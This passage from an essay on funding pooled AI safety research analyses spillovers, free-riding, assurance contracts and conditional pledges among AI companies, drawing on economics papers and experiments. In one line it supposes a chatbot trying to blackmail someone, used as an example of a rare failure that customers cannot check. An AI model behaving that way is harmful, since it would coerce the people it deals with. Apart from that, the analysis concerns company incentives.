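The case for cooperation here rests on spillovers rather than rivalry, and spillovers are very large in a pooled safety fund that publishes everything. The erratum *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1990) suggests that generic research leaks more than applied development, and that spillovers also depend on the terms of the agreement, with the spillover rate β reaching 1 when partners communicate perfectly, for example in a shared laboratory. The threshold of exactly one half comes from a simple case with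 two identical firms, linear demand and certain results, so one should not use it as a test for real funds.

In the same model, the two firms do more research if they can set their output together as well as their research, because they lose less of the gain to competition. When β is 0.8, each firm's research rises from 12.2 to 14.1. But the firms also cut total output from 81 units to 63, which is the kind of collusion that antitrust law exists to prevent.

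### Sharing results without sharing the bill

In theory, an agreement to share safety findings can be worse than no agreement if each company still sets its own research budget. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that firms that share results but set research budgets separately make less technical progress and charge higher prices than firms that work independently. Of the arrangements compared, sharing results and setting budgets jointly produces the largest combined gain to firms and customers when firms compete by choosing quantities, and in most cases when they compete on price. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, report that combining shared results with joint budgets leads to lower prices and higher profits than either alone.

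The numerical example above shows the same thing if β starts at 0.2 and the firms agree to share everything, which raises β to 1. Each firm expects free results from its rival and knows that its own results will help that rival, so it cuts its research from 11.4 to 6.3. Each firm's cost then falls by 12.5 in total, compared with 13.6 before the agreement, even though both firms now use all the results. If the firms also set research jointly, each does 14.3 and each firm's cost falls by 28.6.

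Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, similarly concluded that royalty-free cross-licensing, under which firms may use each other's inventions without charge, lowers innovation even though sharing makes each research dollar more useful. According to reading notes on the paper, *Katz (1986)* (2016), firms in the model first decide whether to join, then how to divide costs and results, then how much research to do, and finally how much to produce. Sharing costs without any extra sharing of knowledge increases research, while sharing knowledge without sharing costs reduces it. In their later article, Katz and Ordover more cautiously conclude that the net effect of cross-licensing could be positive or negative.

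A pooled fund splits the cost of research, so on this point the theory supports it over a promise to publish alone. Katz also found that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition in the product market is weak, when research leaks even without an agreement, when a lot of sharing is feasible, and when the work is basic research. A fund for published AI safety work meets the last three conditions reasonably well but not the first, because the contributors sell close substitutes.

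In theory, pooled research need not replace companies' own research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both. In the model, information from the joint work makes each firm's own work more productive, and joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, a share that rises with spillovers.

The theory is less informative about whether companies will join. Katz and Ordover point out that the members of a joint venture provide a public good for their whole industry if the results leak, so each firm may prefer to stay outside. In 1990 they noted the failure of U.S. Memories, a proposed American venture to make computer memory chips. Many leading computer firms preferred to buy from their existing suppliers, although some observers had predicted that fear of antitrust law would stop the venture.

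### What studies of other industries found

Whether research helps rivals more than it hurts them is partly an empirical question. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to separate the two effects in data on American companies from 1981 to 2001. They measured how close two companies were in technology by comparing the fields of their patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries they sold in. They could tell the effects apart because some pairs were close in one respect and distant in the other. Successful companies may also do more research for unrelated reasons, so the economists used changes in federal and state tax credits to find variation in research spending that the companies had not chosen.

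Research by companies working on similar technologies raised a company's productivity and market value, while research by product rivals lowered its market value. The first effect was much larger. The estimated return on research was 55% to society and 21% to the company that did it, before allowing for the loss of value as knowledge ages. Katz and Ordover cite older estimates by Bernstein and Nadiri, based on 1981 data, in which the social return was roughly double the private return in chemicals and non-electrical machinery, and about ten times as high in scientific instruments.

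These averages fit AI companies poorly. A chemical firm can learn from a company that sells different products, but the leading AI developers use similar methods and compete for the same customers. Both effects should therefore be strong among AI developers, and an average across industries cannot show which is stronger for them. The figures also cover commercial research, much of which aims to win customers from competitors. Research meant only to prevent disasters should take fewer customers from them.

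*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) compares how many patents companies obtained in the targeted technologies before, during and after they took part in research consortia sponsored by the Japanese government. Consortia did better when they concentrated on basic research and when their members had more to learn from one another. They did worse when their members competed more closely in product markets, though this relationship was weak. The pattern agrees with Katz's four conditions. But companies were not assigned to consortia at random, the government helped to pay, and patents would be a poor measure of success for an open safety fund. The study gives some reason to expect rivalry to harm a pool, but no estimate of how much.

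Katz and Ordover's survey is more encouraging about safety. They counted 159 joint research ventures that American companies registered between 1985 and 1989 under a law that reduced their antitrust risk. Many did environmental or safety research, or responded to government directives. Results in these areas leak easily and customers may hardly notice them, so companies had more to gain from sharing the cost and less to fear from helping a rival. But registration was voluntary, many ventures never registered, and the count doesn't show how much research the companies would have done separately.

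### Costs of rivalry that *r* leaves out

The share *r* is the same for every contributor, but in practice a company that is behind often gains more from published results than the leader does. Suppose no gains are competed away and a $40 million pool brings the four companies $64 million in total. The leader already knows half of what the pool will discover, so it gets $8 million, while the company in last place gets $24 million and the others get $16 million each. The leader loses $2 million by paying its $10 million, even though the group gains $24 million. Uneven payments would solve this. If the leader paid $2 million and the last company $18 million, all four would come out $6 million ahead. But both companies have reason to understate their gains so that they pay less, the leader by exaggerating how much it already knows and the last company by playing down how much it needs the results.

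Helping the laggard may also affect safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that race to build an advanced system and divide computing power between performance and safety. When better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, subsidising computing for the less productive company is worse for safety than giving the same subsidy to the more productive one, because it narrows the gap and both companies neglect safety to compete. When performance and safety conflict little, narrowing the gap improves safety. Subsidising a company that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often reduces safety. A safety fund provides knowledge instead of cheap computing, so these results apply to it only if the knowledge also improves performance, which is a real possibility for interpretability and human feedback.

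A company may also be selling safety. If hospitals or banks pay more for a model they believe to be reliable, a safer company can charge a premium, but publishing its methods lets competitors do the same. The company with the best methods bears this loss, whereas *r* spreads losses evenly. The loss depends on whether customers can tell which models are safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that they can in many cases, since even experts find it hard to predict how a neural network will fail. The incentive to withhold methods is therefore strongest for the kinds of safety that customers can check, such as how often a model makes things up.

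Contributors can pay their full share and still hold back their most valuable knowledge. Japan's Very Large Scale Integration project, which ran from 1976 to 1979, brought together Fujitsu, NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Toshiba to catch up with American chip technology. The government put in about $150 million and the companies a similar amount. As Katz and Ordover recount, the project had a difficult start because each company feared that its secrets would leak to the others, some of which had links with American computer makers. The project solved this by dividing the work according to how close it was to market. Staff from all the companies worked together in a new laboratory on the most basic problems, smaller groups handled work nearer to products in two existing joint laboratories, and each company designed its own chips alone.

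An AI fund that takes only money avoids some of this difficulty, because an administrator can count dollars more easily than it can judge whether a company has sent its best scientists. But the fund's researchers may lack the knowledge and model access that only the companies have. The Japanese solution also fits AI safety research only partly. Basic interpretability research is far from the market, but testing a company's newest model is useful mainly because it is close to the market.

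A company that contributes to a pool has fewer resources left for getting ahead of its competitors. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, describe a race in which the company that arrives first earns the most. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its own chance of winning and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their safety work too. They acknowledge that being first may matter less than they assume, since companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. A fund of about $10 million shared among several of the world's largest technology firms is very unlikely to decide the race. Lending senior researchers or large amounts of computing power could be a more serious sacrifice.

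### Accidents that damage every company

Rivals also share some losses. If one company's system causes a disaster, governments may restrict every company and customers may stop trusting the technology. A company therefore benefits when its competitor becomes safer, and price competition does not remove that benefit.

Suppose, in the four-company example with *r* at 0.5, that each dollar in the pool also spares every company 5 cents of expected losses from accidents. Each company now keeps 25 cents per dollar, so the four together break even. If an accident at any of the companies would cost each of them $1 billion, the $40 million pool would have to lower the probability of an accident by 0.2 percentage points to spare them that much. A company paying its $10 million alone would break even only if that money lowered the probability by 0.8 points. The shared danger can therefore give the group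 a reason to fund research even when the reduction in risk is too small to justify one company paying alone.

Companies have a reason to share what they know about safety when a disaster caused by one would hurt them all. In the basic version of Jensen and colleagues' model, such a disaster destroys the prize and imposes a loss on every company. The chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the companies' separate chances, so if four companies each have a 90% chance, the combined chance is only about 66%. If one company discovers a method that raises its own chance to 99% and keeps it secret, the combined chance rises to 72%. If it shares the method and the others adopt it, the combined chance rises to 96%. With $1 billion at stake for each company, sharing would be worth about $240 million to the discoverer, before counting any customers it might lose.

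The calculation assumes that the others do not change their behaviour, but a rival that finds safety easier to achieve might release systems sooner or build more powerful ones. Jensen and colleagues found a similar effect for computing power, which companies can use for safety or performance. If both grow with the square root of computing power, making computing power cheaper for everyone lowers safety whenever a 1% gain in performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1%. They found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of assumptions, and did not prove that they always hold.

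A shared loss led the American nuclear industry to cooperate. After the accident at Three Mile Island, it created and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares its findings within the industry. Askell, Brundage and Clark discuss this example in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). They note that observers generally rate the institute above Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's scheme, possibly because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties. Fear of another accident may lead companies to cooperate but not be enough to make them keep their commitments.

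The incentive is probably weaker in AI than the arithmetic implies, for several reasons. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster that would devastate a country may cost it no more than one that would only bankrupt it. An accident may also send customers to a rival instead of driving them away from AI, in which case competitors gain from it. And executives who think a disaster unlikely will not pay much to prevent one, whatever its true probability.

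### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues bring these incentives together in a simple game. Each company can cooperate, by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level, or defect, by letting it fall. What it does depends on how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate and on the value of the four possible outcomes. This yields five factors that make cooperation more likely, and OpenAI's summary of the work gives an illustration of each:

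| Factor | What it means | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A company expects the others to cooperate | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all cooperate | Fraud specialists from different firms exchange methods |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Electronics makers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so a maker that refused was no threat |
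| Low advantage | Defecting while others cooperate brings little | A maker gains nothing from a USB plug that fits no other device |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if all defect | The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island |

The game concerns a company's own safety practices, but it also applies to a fund. In the earlier example of four companies, with no competed-away share, let *p* be the probability that the other three all pay, assuming for simplicity that otherwise none of them do. A company that pays gains $6 million if the others pay and loses $6 million if they don't, for an average of 12*p* − 6 million dollars. A company that holds back averages 12*p* million dollars. Holding back is better by $6 million at every value of *p*, so trust in the others alone gives a company no financial reason to pay.

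A company's trust in the others starts to affect its decision once it has less to gain by defecting. Suppose a company that holds back while the others pay loses $8 million in goodwill with regulators and recruits. Holding back then brings only 4*p*, and the company will pay if it thinks the others are more than 75% likely to pay. If the fund also refunded the company when the others failed to pay, the company would no longer risk losing its contribution. It would then pay however little it trusted the others, as long as there was some chance they would pay.

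Strong competition between the contributors changes this analysis. When *r* is 0.5, each company loses $2 million if all pay and nothing if none do, so there is no shared upside. Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as one in which everyone involved would be better off if all cooperated, and by that definition the companies no longer have one. They would agree that the pool should not exist, and greater trust would only make it easier for them to abandon it together. The five factors help to close the gap between each company's interest and the group's. The public's interest affects the companies' decisions only to the extent that regulation, liability or public opinion turns harm to outsiders into a cost for them.

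Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the game is simplified. Real companies can cooperate to different degrees, neglect safety unintentionally, and misread what others are doing. They also interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier because a company that defects can expect others to respond. A fund that collects money every year and reports who has paid would give contributors more chances to respond to defection than a single announcement would.

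### Do companies share safety results but pay for too few?

Some people who follow the industry expect AI companies to share safety findings freely but be reluctant to spend money on safety. They reason that customers respond differently to different failures. If one chatbot cannot solve a problem, a competitor can show that its own can, and the customer switches. But if a chatbot tries to blackmail someone, a competitor will struggle to prove that its own would not, because such events are rare, and the customer may give up on AI products in general. Companies would therefore want their rivals to avoid dangerous failures but still fail at ordinary tasks.

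Each company still receives only part of the benefit of preventing such failures, so it spends too little. It may spend even less if it expects to receive others' findings free, as in the models of Kamien and colleagues. Companies can share results readily and still underfund the research that produces them, because publishing a finished result costs little, while the research must be paid for before anyone knows whether it will work.

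The main objection is that much safety research is also product research. Customers notice when a model refuses a harmless request, and they can compare suppliers within minutes. A company that solves such a problem therefore has reason to pay for the solution and keep it private, which reverses both parts of the claim. Tsoy's result for firms that keep the benefit of their own safety training also supports the point about spending. Companies can also keep results private because of security concerns.

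Another objection is that the claim assumes companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make this assumption to study a pessimistic case and say they do not believe it. Founders and employees may want to prevent a catastrophe regardless of profit, which could raise spending on the work the market neglects. But competition limits this spending, since a company that spends much more than its rivals on unprofitable work may fall behind.

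There is little evidence either way. The papers that Delaney and colleagues collected show that leading companies share some of their safety work, but not what proportion. Many of the papers concern human feedback, which is commercially useful, so their publication seems to conflict with the claim that companies share only what customers cannot see. But researchers may have published those methods for recognition, or before anyone knew how valuable they would be. The claim seems most plausible for rare and severe failures that would discredit the whole industry. A company has little to lose by telling its rivals what it has learned about such failures, but it also has little reason to be the one that pays for the research.

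## Pledges that bind only if others pay

A company that will not fund shared research by itself may be willing to pay if its competitors do. It can make a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if certain others pay or the total reaches a stated amount. In an assurance contract, everyone's pledges become binding once they reach a threshold together. If they fall short, the pledges lapse and anyone who has already paid gets a refund. Crowdfunding campaigns often work this way.

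### What a signature is worth

In the earlier example, four companies each decide whether to pay $10 million, and no gains are competed away. Under a contract that needs all four signatures, a company that signs nets $6 million if the other three sign, and otherwise pays nothing and gets nothing. A company that refuses always gets nothing, because its refusal voids the contract, so signing never leaves a company worse off than refusing. Without a contract, each company was $6 million better off holding back. The contract removes that advantage because, if the other three sign, the fourth company's decision determines whether the pool holds $40 million or nothing.

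Suppose the companies worry that one of them will block the fund, so they agree that three signatures are enough. Each company that signs still pays $10 million:

| Other companies that sign | Net result if it signs | Net result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | $0 | $0 |
| Two | $2m | $0 |
| Three | $6m | $12m |

A company will sign if it expects exactly two of the other three to sign, because the fund would fail without it. If it expects all three to sign, it does better by staying out, so each company wants to be the one that doesn't sign.

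If they cannot agree on who that should be, each may end up leaving its decision to chance. When each company signs with a probability of one half, it gains $1.5 million on average whether it signs or stays out, so none has a reason to change. At least three companies then sign in only 5 of the 16 equally likely cases, so the fund fails more than two-thirds of the time, even though the looser rule was meant to make it more likely to form.

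Unanimity avoids this problem but gives every company a veto. A technical leader that would gain less than its $10 million share will refuse to sign. A company that values the fund may also hold out for better terms, because the other three would gain a combined $18 million if it signed. If they covered its entire share, each would pay about $13.3 million in total and still come out about $2.7 million ahead. Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as the group grows. If each company independently has a 90% chance of signing, a unanimous contract succeeds 66% of the time with four companies and 35% of the time with ten.

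A unanimous contract also works only if the companies believe that one refusal will end the fund. If one of the four refuses, the other three could sign a new contract, since a $30 million pool would still net each of them $2 million. A company that expects this can refuse and collect its $12 million without contributing.

Moderate competition removes that temptation. When the competed-away share *r* is 0.25, a $30 million pool returns only $9 million to each company that paid $10 million, so the remaining three would abandon the fund. The fourth company therefore knows that refusing would end it. In this example, the threat is believable only when *r* is above about 0.17, and the full contract is worth signing only when *r* is below 0.375.

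When *r* is 0.5, even the unanimous contract fails, because each company would lose $2 million if all four paid. Someone outside the group would have to add money.

### Thresholds and refunds in theory

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a more flexible contract in which contributors choose how much to offer. Their example is a group of neighbours who want a streetlight. A collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and otherwise returns the money. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this rule produces the light whenever it is worth more to the neighbours than it costs, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them.

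Suppose a research project costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to each of two foundations. If each offers $5 million, neither wants to change its offer, because a smaller offer would cancel the project and a larger one would waste money. The same is true of any other split that covers the cost without charging either foundation more than $6 million. But if both offer nothing, neither wants to change its offer then either, because it would have to pay $10 million alone for a $6 million benefit.

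Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this bad outcome by assuming that contributors avoid offers that could never serve them better than some alternative. No foundation would offer more than $6 million, so each knows that the project needs at least $4 million from it. A smaller offer is bound to fail, but a larger one might succeed, and the money is refunded if it doesn't. Once both offer more than $4 million, either one would gain by covering the remaining gap.

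The argument assumes that each foundation knows what the project is worth to the others. Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, although a little uncertainty makes little difference to the result. With more uncertainty, a contributor may offer too little, risking the project's failure in the hope of paying less. AI companies would have this problem, since each can only guess what a rival would gain from the research.

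Research can also be done at many scales, which makes a threshold harder to defend. Suppose the first phase of a project costs $10 million and is worth $10 million to each of two foundations, while a second phase costs another $13 million and is worth $7 million to each. Each phase is worth more to the two foundations together than it costs. To fund both phases, at least one foundation must pay $11.5 million or more. If that foundation cuts its gift by $10 million, the remaining $13 million still pays for the first phase. It will therefore make the cut, because it saves $10 million and loses only the second phase, which is worth $7 million to it.

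Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting for each phase separately and stopping at the first phase that falls short, so that each round is again an all-or-nothing decision. In most safety research, however, nothing forces an administrator to stop. An administrator who hopes for $40 million and receives $30 million can still pay for useful work. If contributors expect the administrator to spend whatever arrives, they again have the usual reasons to free-ride. The contract must therefore require the administrator to refund the money whenever the total falls short of the $40 million target, even if it reaches $39 million.

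### Paying companies when the contract fails

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) separates two reasons for refusing to contribute. In the paper's example, a town needs a six-foot dyke to hold back a flood. One resident may stay at home because he fears that too few others will help and his work will be wasted. Another may stay at home because he expects enough people to come without him. If the mayor promises to start only when enough people have turned up, nobody risks wasting effort, but residents are still tempted to free-ride. Requiring everyone to take part would make free-riding impossible.

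Even then, companies may not sign because they expect others to refuse. Under the unanimous contract, the companies' decisions can combine in 16 ways. In 12 of them, no company could gain by changing its own decision, but in 11 of those 12 the fund stays empty. At least two companies refuse in each of those 11 cases, so one more signature makes no difference. A small cost of signing, such as legal fees, makes this problem worse. A company that expects a refusal would lose money by signing, so it refuses too, which confirms the others' doubts.

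Tabarrok's answer is a dominant assurance contract, which also pays those who signed if the threshold is missed. Suppose that each signatory would receive $0.5 million:

| What the other three do | Signs plain contract | Signs dominant contract | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sign | $6m | $6m | $0 |
| At least one refuses | $0 | $0.5m | $0 |

A company does better by signing the dominant contract than by refusing, whatever it expects its rivals to do. If all four companies understand this, they all sign and nobody receives the failure payment. Similarly, deposit insurance stops people from rushing to withdraw their savings, so the insurer seldom has to pay.

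Someone must still guarantee the payment. A contract that needs four signatures can fail with at most three, so the guarantor risks at most $1.5 million. To fund the guarantee themselves, the companies would first have to agree on who should pay for it, which is the kind of problem the guarantee is meant to solve. In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur offers the contract for profit. Here, the research is worth $16 million to each company, so an entrepreneur could charge each of them almost that much, spend $40 million on the research and keep nearly $24 million. Competition between entrepreneurs would bring the price down towards $10 million each. For a safety fund, a foundation seems a more natural guarantor, since it would risk $1.5 million to raise $40 million from the companies.

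The foundation could still lose its money if it misjudged how much the companies valued the research. When *r* is 0.5, a company loses $2 million if the contract succeeds but gains $0.5 million if it signs and the contract fails. Tabarrok shows that in such cases the contract will fall exactly one signature short. Three companies sign and collect $0.5 million each, while the fourth refuses because its signature would trigger the contract. The foundation pays $1.5 million and gets no research. To avoid this, the foundation would need a rough idea of *r*, which nobody has measured for safety research.

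If the contract requires only three signatures, the payment ensures that at least three companies sign, but the fourth can still free-ride by staying out and using the results.

Tabarrok also considers contributors who know how much they value the good themselves but not how much others do. In one example, the group is large, valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the cost of the good is ignored. The entrepreneur makes the most profit by requiring about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds about half the time. It succeeds much more often if contributors value the good about equally. A failure payment therefore deals more reliably with self-fulfilling pessimism than with ignorance about what others want.

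### Letting each company set its own condition

An assurance contract has one threshold for everyone. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each party instead chooses its own threshold *k* and says it will contribute if at least *k* parties contribute in total.

Suppose three companies each pledge to pay if at least three companies contribute, counting themselves, and a fourth, more cautious company requires four. If the administrator looks for the largest group whose conditions all hold, all four companies pay. If one of the less cautious companies withdraws, only three remain, so the cautious company's condition fails. That leaves two companies that each require three contributors, so nobody pays.

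A company cannot lose by pledging to pay only if enough companies contribute for it to gain. In the example, that means requiring three or four contributors, because each would net $2 million with three but lose $2 million with two. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if parties choose only such risk-free conditions, and change them over time in ways that improve their own results, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

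An arrangement can be Pareto efficient even if some companies don't pay. If three companies pay and the fourth free-rides, the fourth nets $12 million. It would net only $6 million if it also paid, so the arrangement is Pareto efficient even though the group would gain $6 million from the extra contribution. In Reischmann and Oechssler's laboratory experiment, all stable outcomes fitted their prediction, whether or not players knew each other's values. Contributions were also significantly higher than when people simply chose whether to give.

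*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the method to amounts, so a party can offer to contribute *x* if the total reaches *y*. This would suit companies with unequal stakes. A technical leader could offer $2 million and a company in last place $18 million, each only if the pool reaches $40 million. Both methods rely on parties adjusting their offers over repeated rounds, so they would suit a fund that collects every year better than one that collects only once.

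### What happens in experiments

An early laboratory test supported the theory. Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, told the members of each group the threshold and everyone's income and values, and refunded contributions that fell short. Groups of five reached the threshold in 86% of rounds and groups of ten in 64%, according to a table by Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*

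Later results were weaker. Alberti and Cartwright put the typical success rate at 40% to 60%, citing a meta-analysis by Croson and Marks. An important factor is the step return, the total value of the good to the group divided by its cost. In Croson and Marks's own experiment, groups of five students played 25 rounds. In each round, every student had 55 tokens and the group needed to raise 125. Groups succeeded 33% of the time when the step return was 1.2, 59% when it was 2 and 63% when it was 3. These rates are rough because there were only four groups at each level.

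The four-company fund has a step return of 1.6 when no gains are competed away. When *r* is 0.25, it falls to 1.2, the level at which only a third of the students' attempts succeeded. Even with refunds, each student could hope to give less while the others gave more.

Alberti and Cartwright kept the step return at 2 and changed how much money students had compared with what they needed to give:

| Tokens each student had | Average needed from each | Share of tokens needed | Success rate |
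|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50 | 91% | 71% |
| 30 | 25 | 83% | 65% |
| 55 | 25 | 45% | 50% |
| 70 | 25 | 36% | 60% |
| 55 | 10 | 18% | 70% |

Groups did best when the project needed either almost everyone's tokens or very few. In the first case, a student could see that the project would fail without him, as a company can under a unanimous contract. In the second, students had little to gain by free-riding. Groups did worst in between, where a student could save a lot by giving nothing and the others had enough tokens to make up for it. But the experiment had only 24 groups, and most of the differences were statistically weak.

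On this evidence, large AI companies might do fairly well, since $10 million is a small share of their budgets. But the students with plenty of tokens still failed in 30% of rounds.

Paying contributors a bonus when a campaign fails seems to help campaigns succeed. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students into groups of ten and gave each student a private value for a project. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars, and members could see contributions as they arrived. In some campaigns, contributors to a failed project received a refund plus a 20% bonus. In others, the bonus applied only to contributions made in the first minute.

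| Terms if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% on all contributions | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% on early contributions | 67.0% | 50 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Without a bonus, about 22% of students gave nothing to the projects that failed, compared with about 8% with one. This fits Tabarrok's argument that the bonus discourages people from giving up on a project in advance.

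The early bonus was cheaper because it covered fewer contributions and slightly fewer projects failed. Based on the reported averages, a bonus on all contributions cost about 7% of the fundraising target per campaign, and the early bonus cost about 4%. These averages include successful campaigns, which cost nothing. For a $40 million pool, the bonuses would cost about $2.9 million and $1.7 million, respectively. Cason and colleagues found that the extra successes were worth more than the bonuses, and Cason and Zubrickas reached a similar conclusion in an earlier experiment with several projects competing for money.

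These results also suggest that the guarantor may need to offer a larger payment than the theory implies. In theory, any payment that exceeds the cost of signing is enough, but in the experiment a 10% bonus produced fewer successes than a 20% bonus. The $0.5 million payment in the four-company example is only 5% of each pledge. Even with the most successful bonus, a third of projects failed, although every project was worth to the group at least one and a half times what it cost.

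A guarantor's offer of a bonus may itself reassure contributors. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) argue in *Signaling Quality* that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it. Investors can therefore treat the offer as evidence of quality. For a safety fund, the offer would mainly show that the guarantor expected enough companies to sign, and would be weaker evidence that the research was good.

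### What a company can credibly promise

In these experiments, software collected the money and enforced the rules. With real companies, someone has to check that each has done what it promised, which is much easier for cash than for anything else. Each company could deposit $10 million with a bank that releases the money to the fund only when all four deposits have arrived, and otherwise returns it, so nobody would need to trust a rival's promise. The main cost is lost interest. At 5% a year, a six-month wait costs each company $0.25 million, and a failure payment would have to exceed that for signing to remain the best choice.

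A company might prefer to contribute computing power. Suppose the computing sells for $10 million but costs the company $4 million to supply. If the contract counts this as $10 million, the company has met its pledge for much less than its rivals paid. The fund may still benefit, provided it would otherwise have bought the same computing. In that case, the contribution adds $10 million to the pool and returns $4 million to the company, so the company breaks even even if no one else pays.

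This works only if the company has capacity to spare. When chips are scarce, giving them to the fund delays the company's own products, which could cost far more than $4 million. A company might then offer old hardware, or hours when nobody else wants the machines. A useful pledge would have to specify the type of chip, the dates and whether urgent commercial work could interrupt the fund's researchers' access. Staff time is even harder to check, because payroll records show how many people a company lent but not whether they were the people the fund needed.

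Companies can also relabel money they were already spending. Suppose each of the four already gives $6 million a year to outside safety researchers and moves all of it into the pool. The pool receives $40 million and every company has kept its promise, but only $16 million is new. The contract could forbid companies from cutting their other safety grants, and an auditor could compare this year's spending with last year's. But an auditor can't observe what a company would have spent next year without the pool. A company could also hide a cut by counting more of its product development as safety spending.

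In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out that it was unclear how much computing power this was. Because the wording covered only computing power already secured, and the company's total was growing exponentially, the promised amount could look quite small by 2027.

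Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and this doubled every year. It would have 1,600 units by July 2027. The promised 20 units would then be 1.25% of the total, and the company could still truthfully say it had kept its promise.

In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was to do this research. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since more than three of the four years remained. But the promise set no yearly minimum that outsiders could have used to judge whether the company was on course.

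People may even disagree about whether a company made a promise at all. Politico reported that leading AI companies had committed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Stein-Perlman could not find a good source for this commitment and suspected that people had exaggerated a vaguer discussion at the 2023 AI safety summit, though he had not heard anyone at the companies deny the commitment. Such disputes would be especially damaging to a conditional pledge, because a company could avoid paying by arguing that its rivals had never committed themselves.

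### Conditional pledges proposed for AI companies

AI companies already make conditional promises, but the conditions usually concern their own models. The Carnegie Endowment calls these "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that users cannot easily obtain that help. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks along these lines by mid-2024. A company may have to bear the burden of such a promise even if its competitors do nothing, so these commitments don't solve the free-riding problem that conditional pledges are meant to address.

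AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's website, proposes conditional pledges for safety measures that would be worthwhile if every leading company adopted them but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. A company should commit to such a measure if it gets assurance that all the others will adopt it too, and should explain what would count as assurance. Contributing to a pooled fund is a good example of such a measure, at least when *r* is low.

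The explanation of what counts as assurance is probably the most important part, because without it the company that made the pledge also decides whether its condition has been met. The pledge must also say who "all the others" are. A long list gives every company on it a veto, including any with no interest in safety, while a short list may leave out the competitor that the signatories fear most. A pledge may also be empty, since a company that would lose money on the fund can safely promise to join if it is confident that someone else will refuse.

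*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar pledge for employees rather than companies. Researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for several months if at least a set number of people at each leading company did the same. The organisers would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, but would publish running totals for each company without naming it. A fund could keep companies' pledges secret in the same way, since a company might not want to be known as the only one that offered to pay.

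Secrecy makes checking harder because the organisers would have to confirm where each person works without alerting the employer. The proposal's author does not think there is a completely safe way to verify a work email address. Checking would be easier for a fund with a handful of corporate contributors, since a trusted administrator could ask each company for a signed offer.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examine the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Drawing on work by Bagnoli and Lipman and by Tabarrok, they suggest that the clause should bind a company only if all its competitors have signed.

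In one model, companies race to develop a very powerful AI system, and putting more effort into safety slows a company down. The leader chooses a safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, equal to Δ/*e*, capped at 100%. Δ is the size of its lead, and *e* is how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 25%.

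Now suppose the winner must donate 80% of the prize, and every company values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Companies then lose much less when a rival wins, and the leader chooses full safety. Measured against a prize of 1, the leader's expected benefit rises from 0.25 to 0.84 and its closest rival's from 0.05 to 0.68, so both would sign. But if they valued a donated dollar at only 10 cents, safety would rise to just 35% and both would be worse off than without the clause. The result therefore depends heavily on how much companies value the causes that receive the money.

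A windfall clause is also hard to enforce because the payment comes due only after one company has become extraordinarily rich. Bova and colleagues note that the company might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The four companies that announced the AI Safety Fund in 2023 promised far smaller sums, which an administrator could collect before any company had such power. They announced their support together, so each may have known that the others would pay. But if one company fails to pay, a joint announcement does not by itself release the others from their promises or return their money.

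## Who pays first, and why payment is delayed

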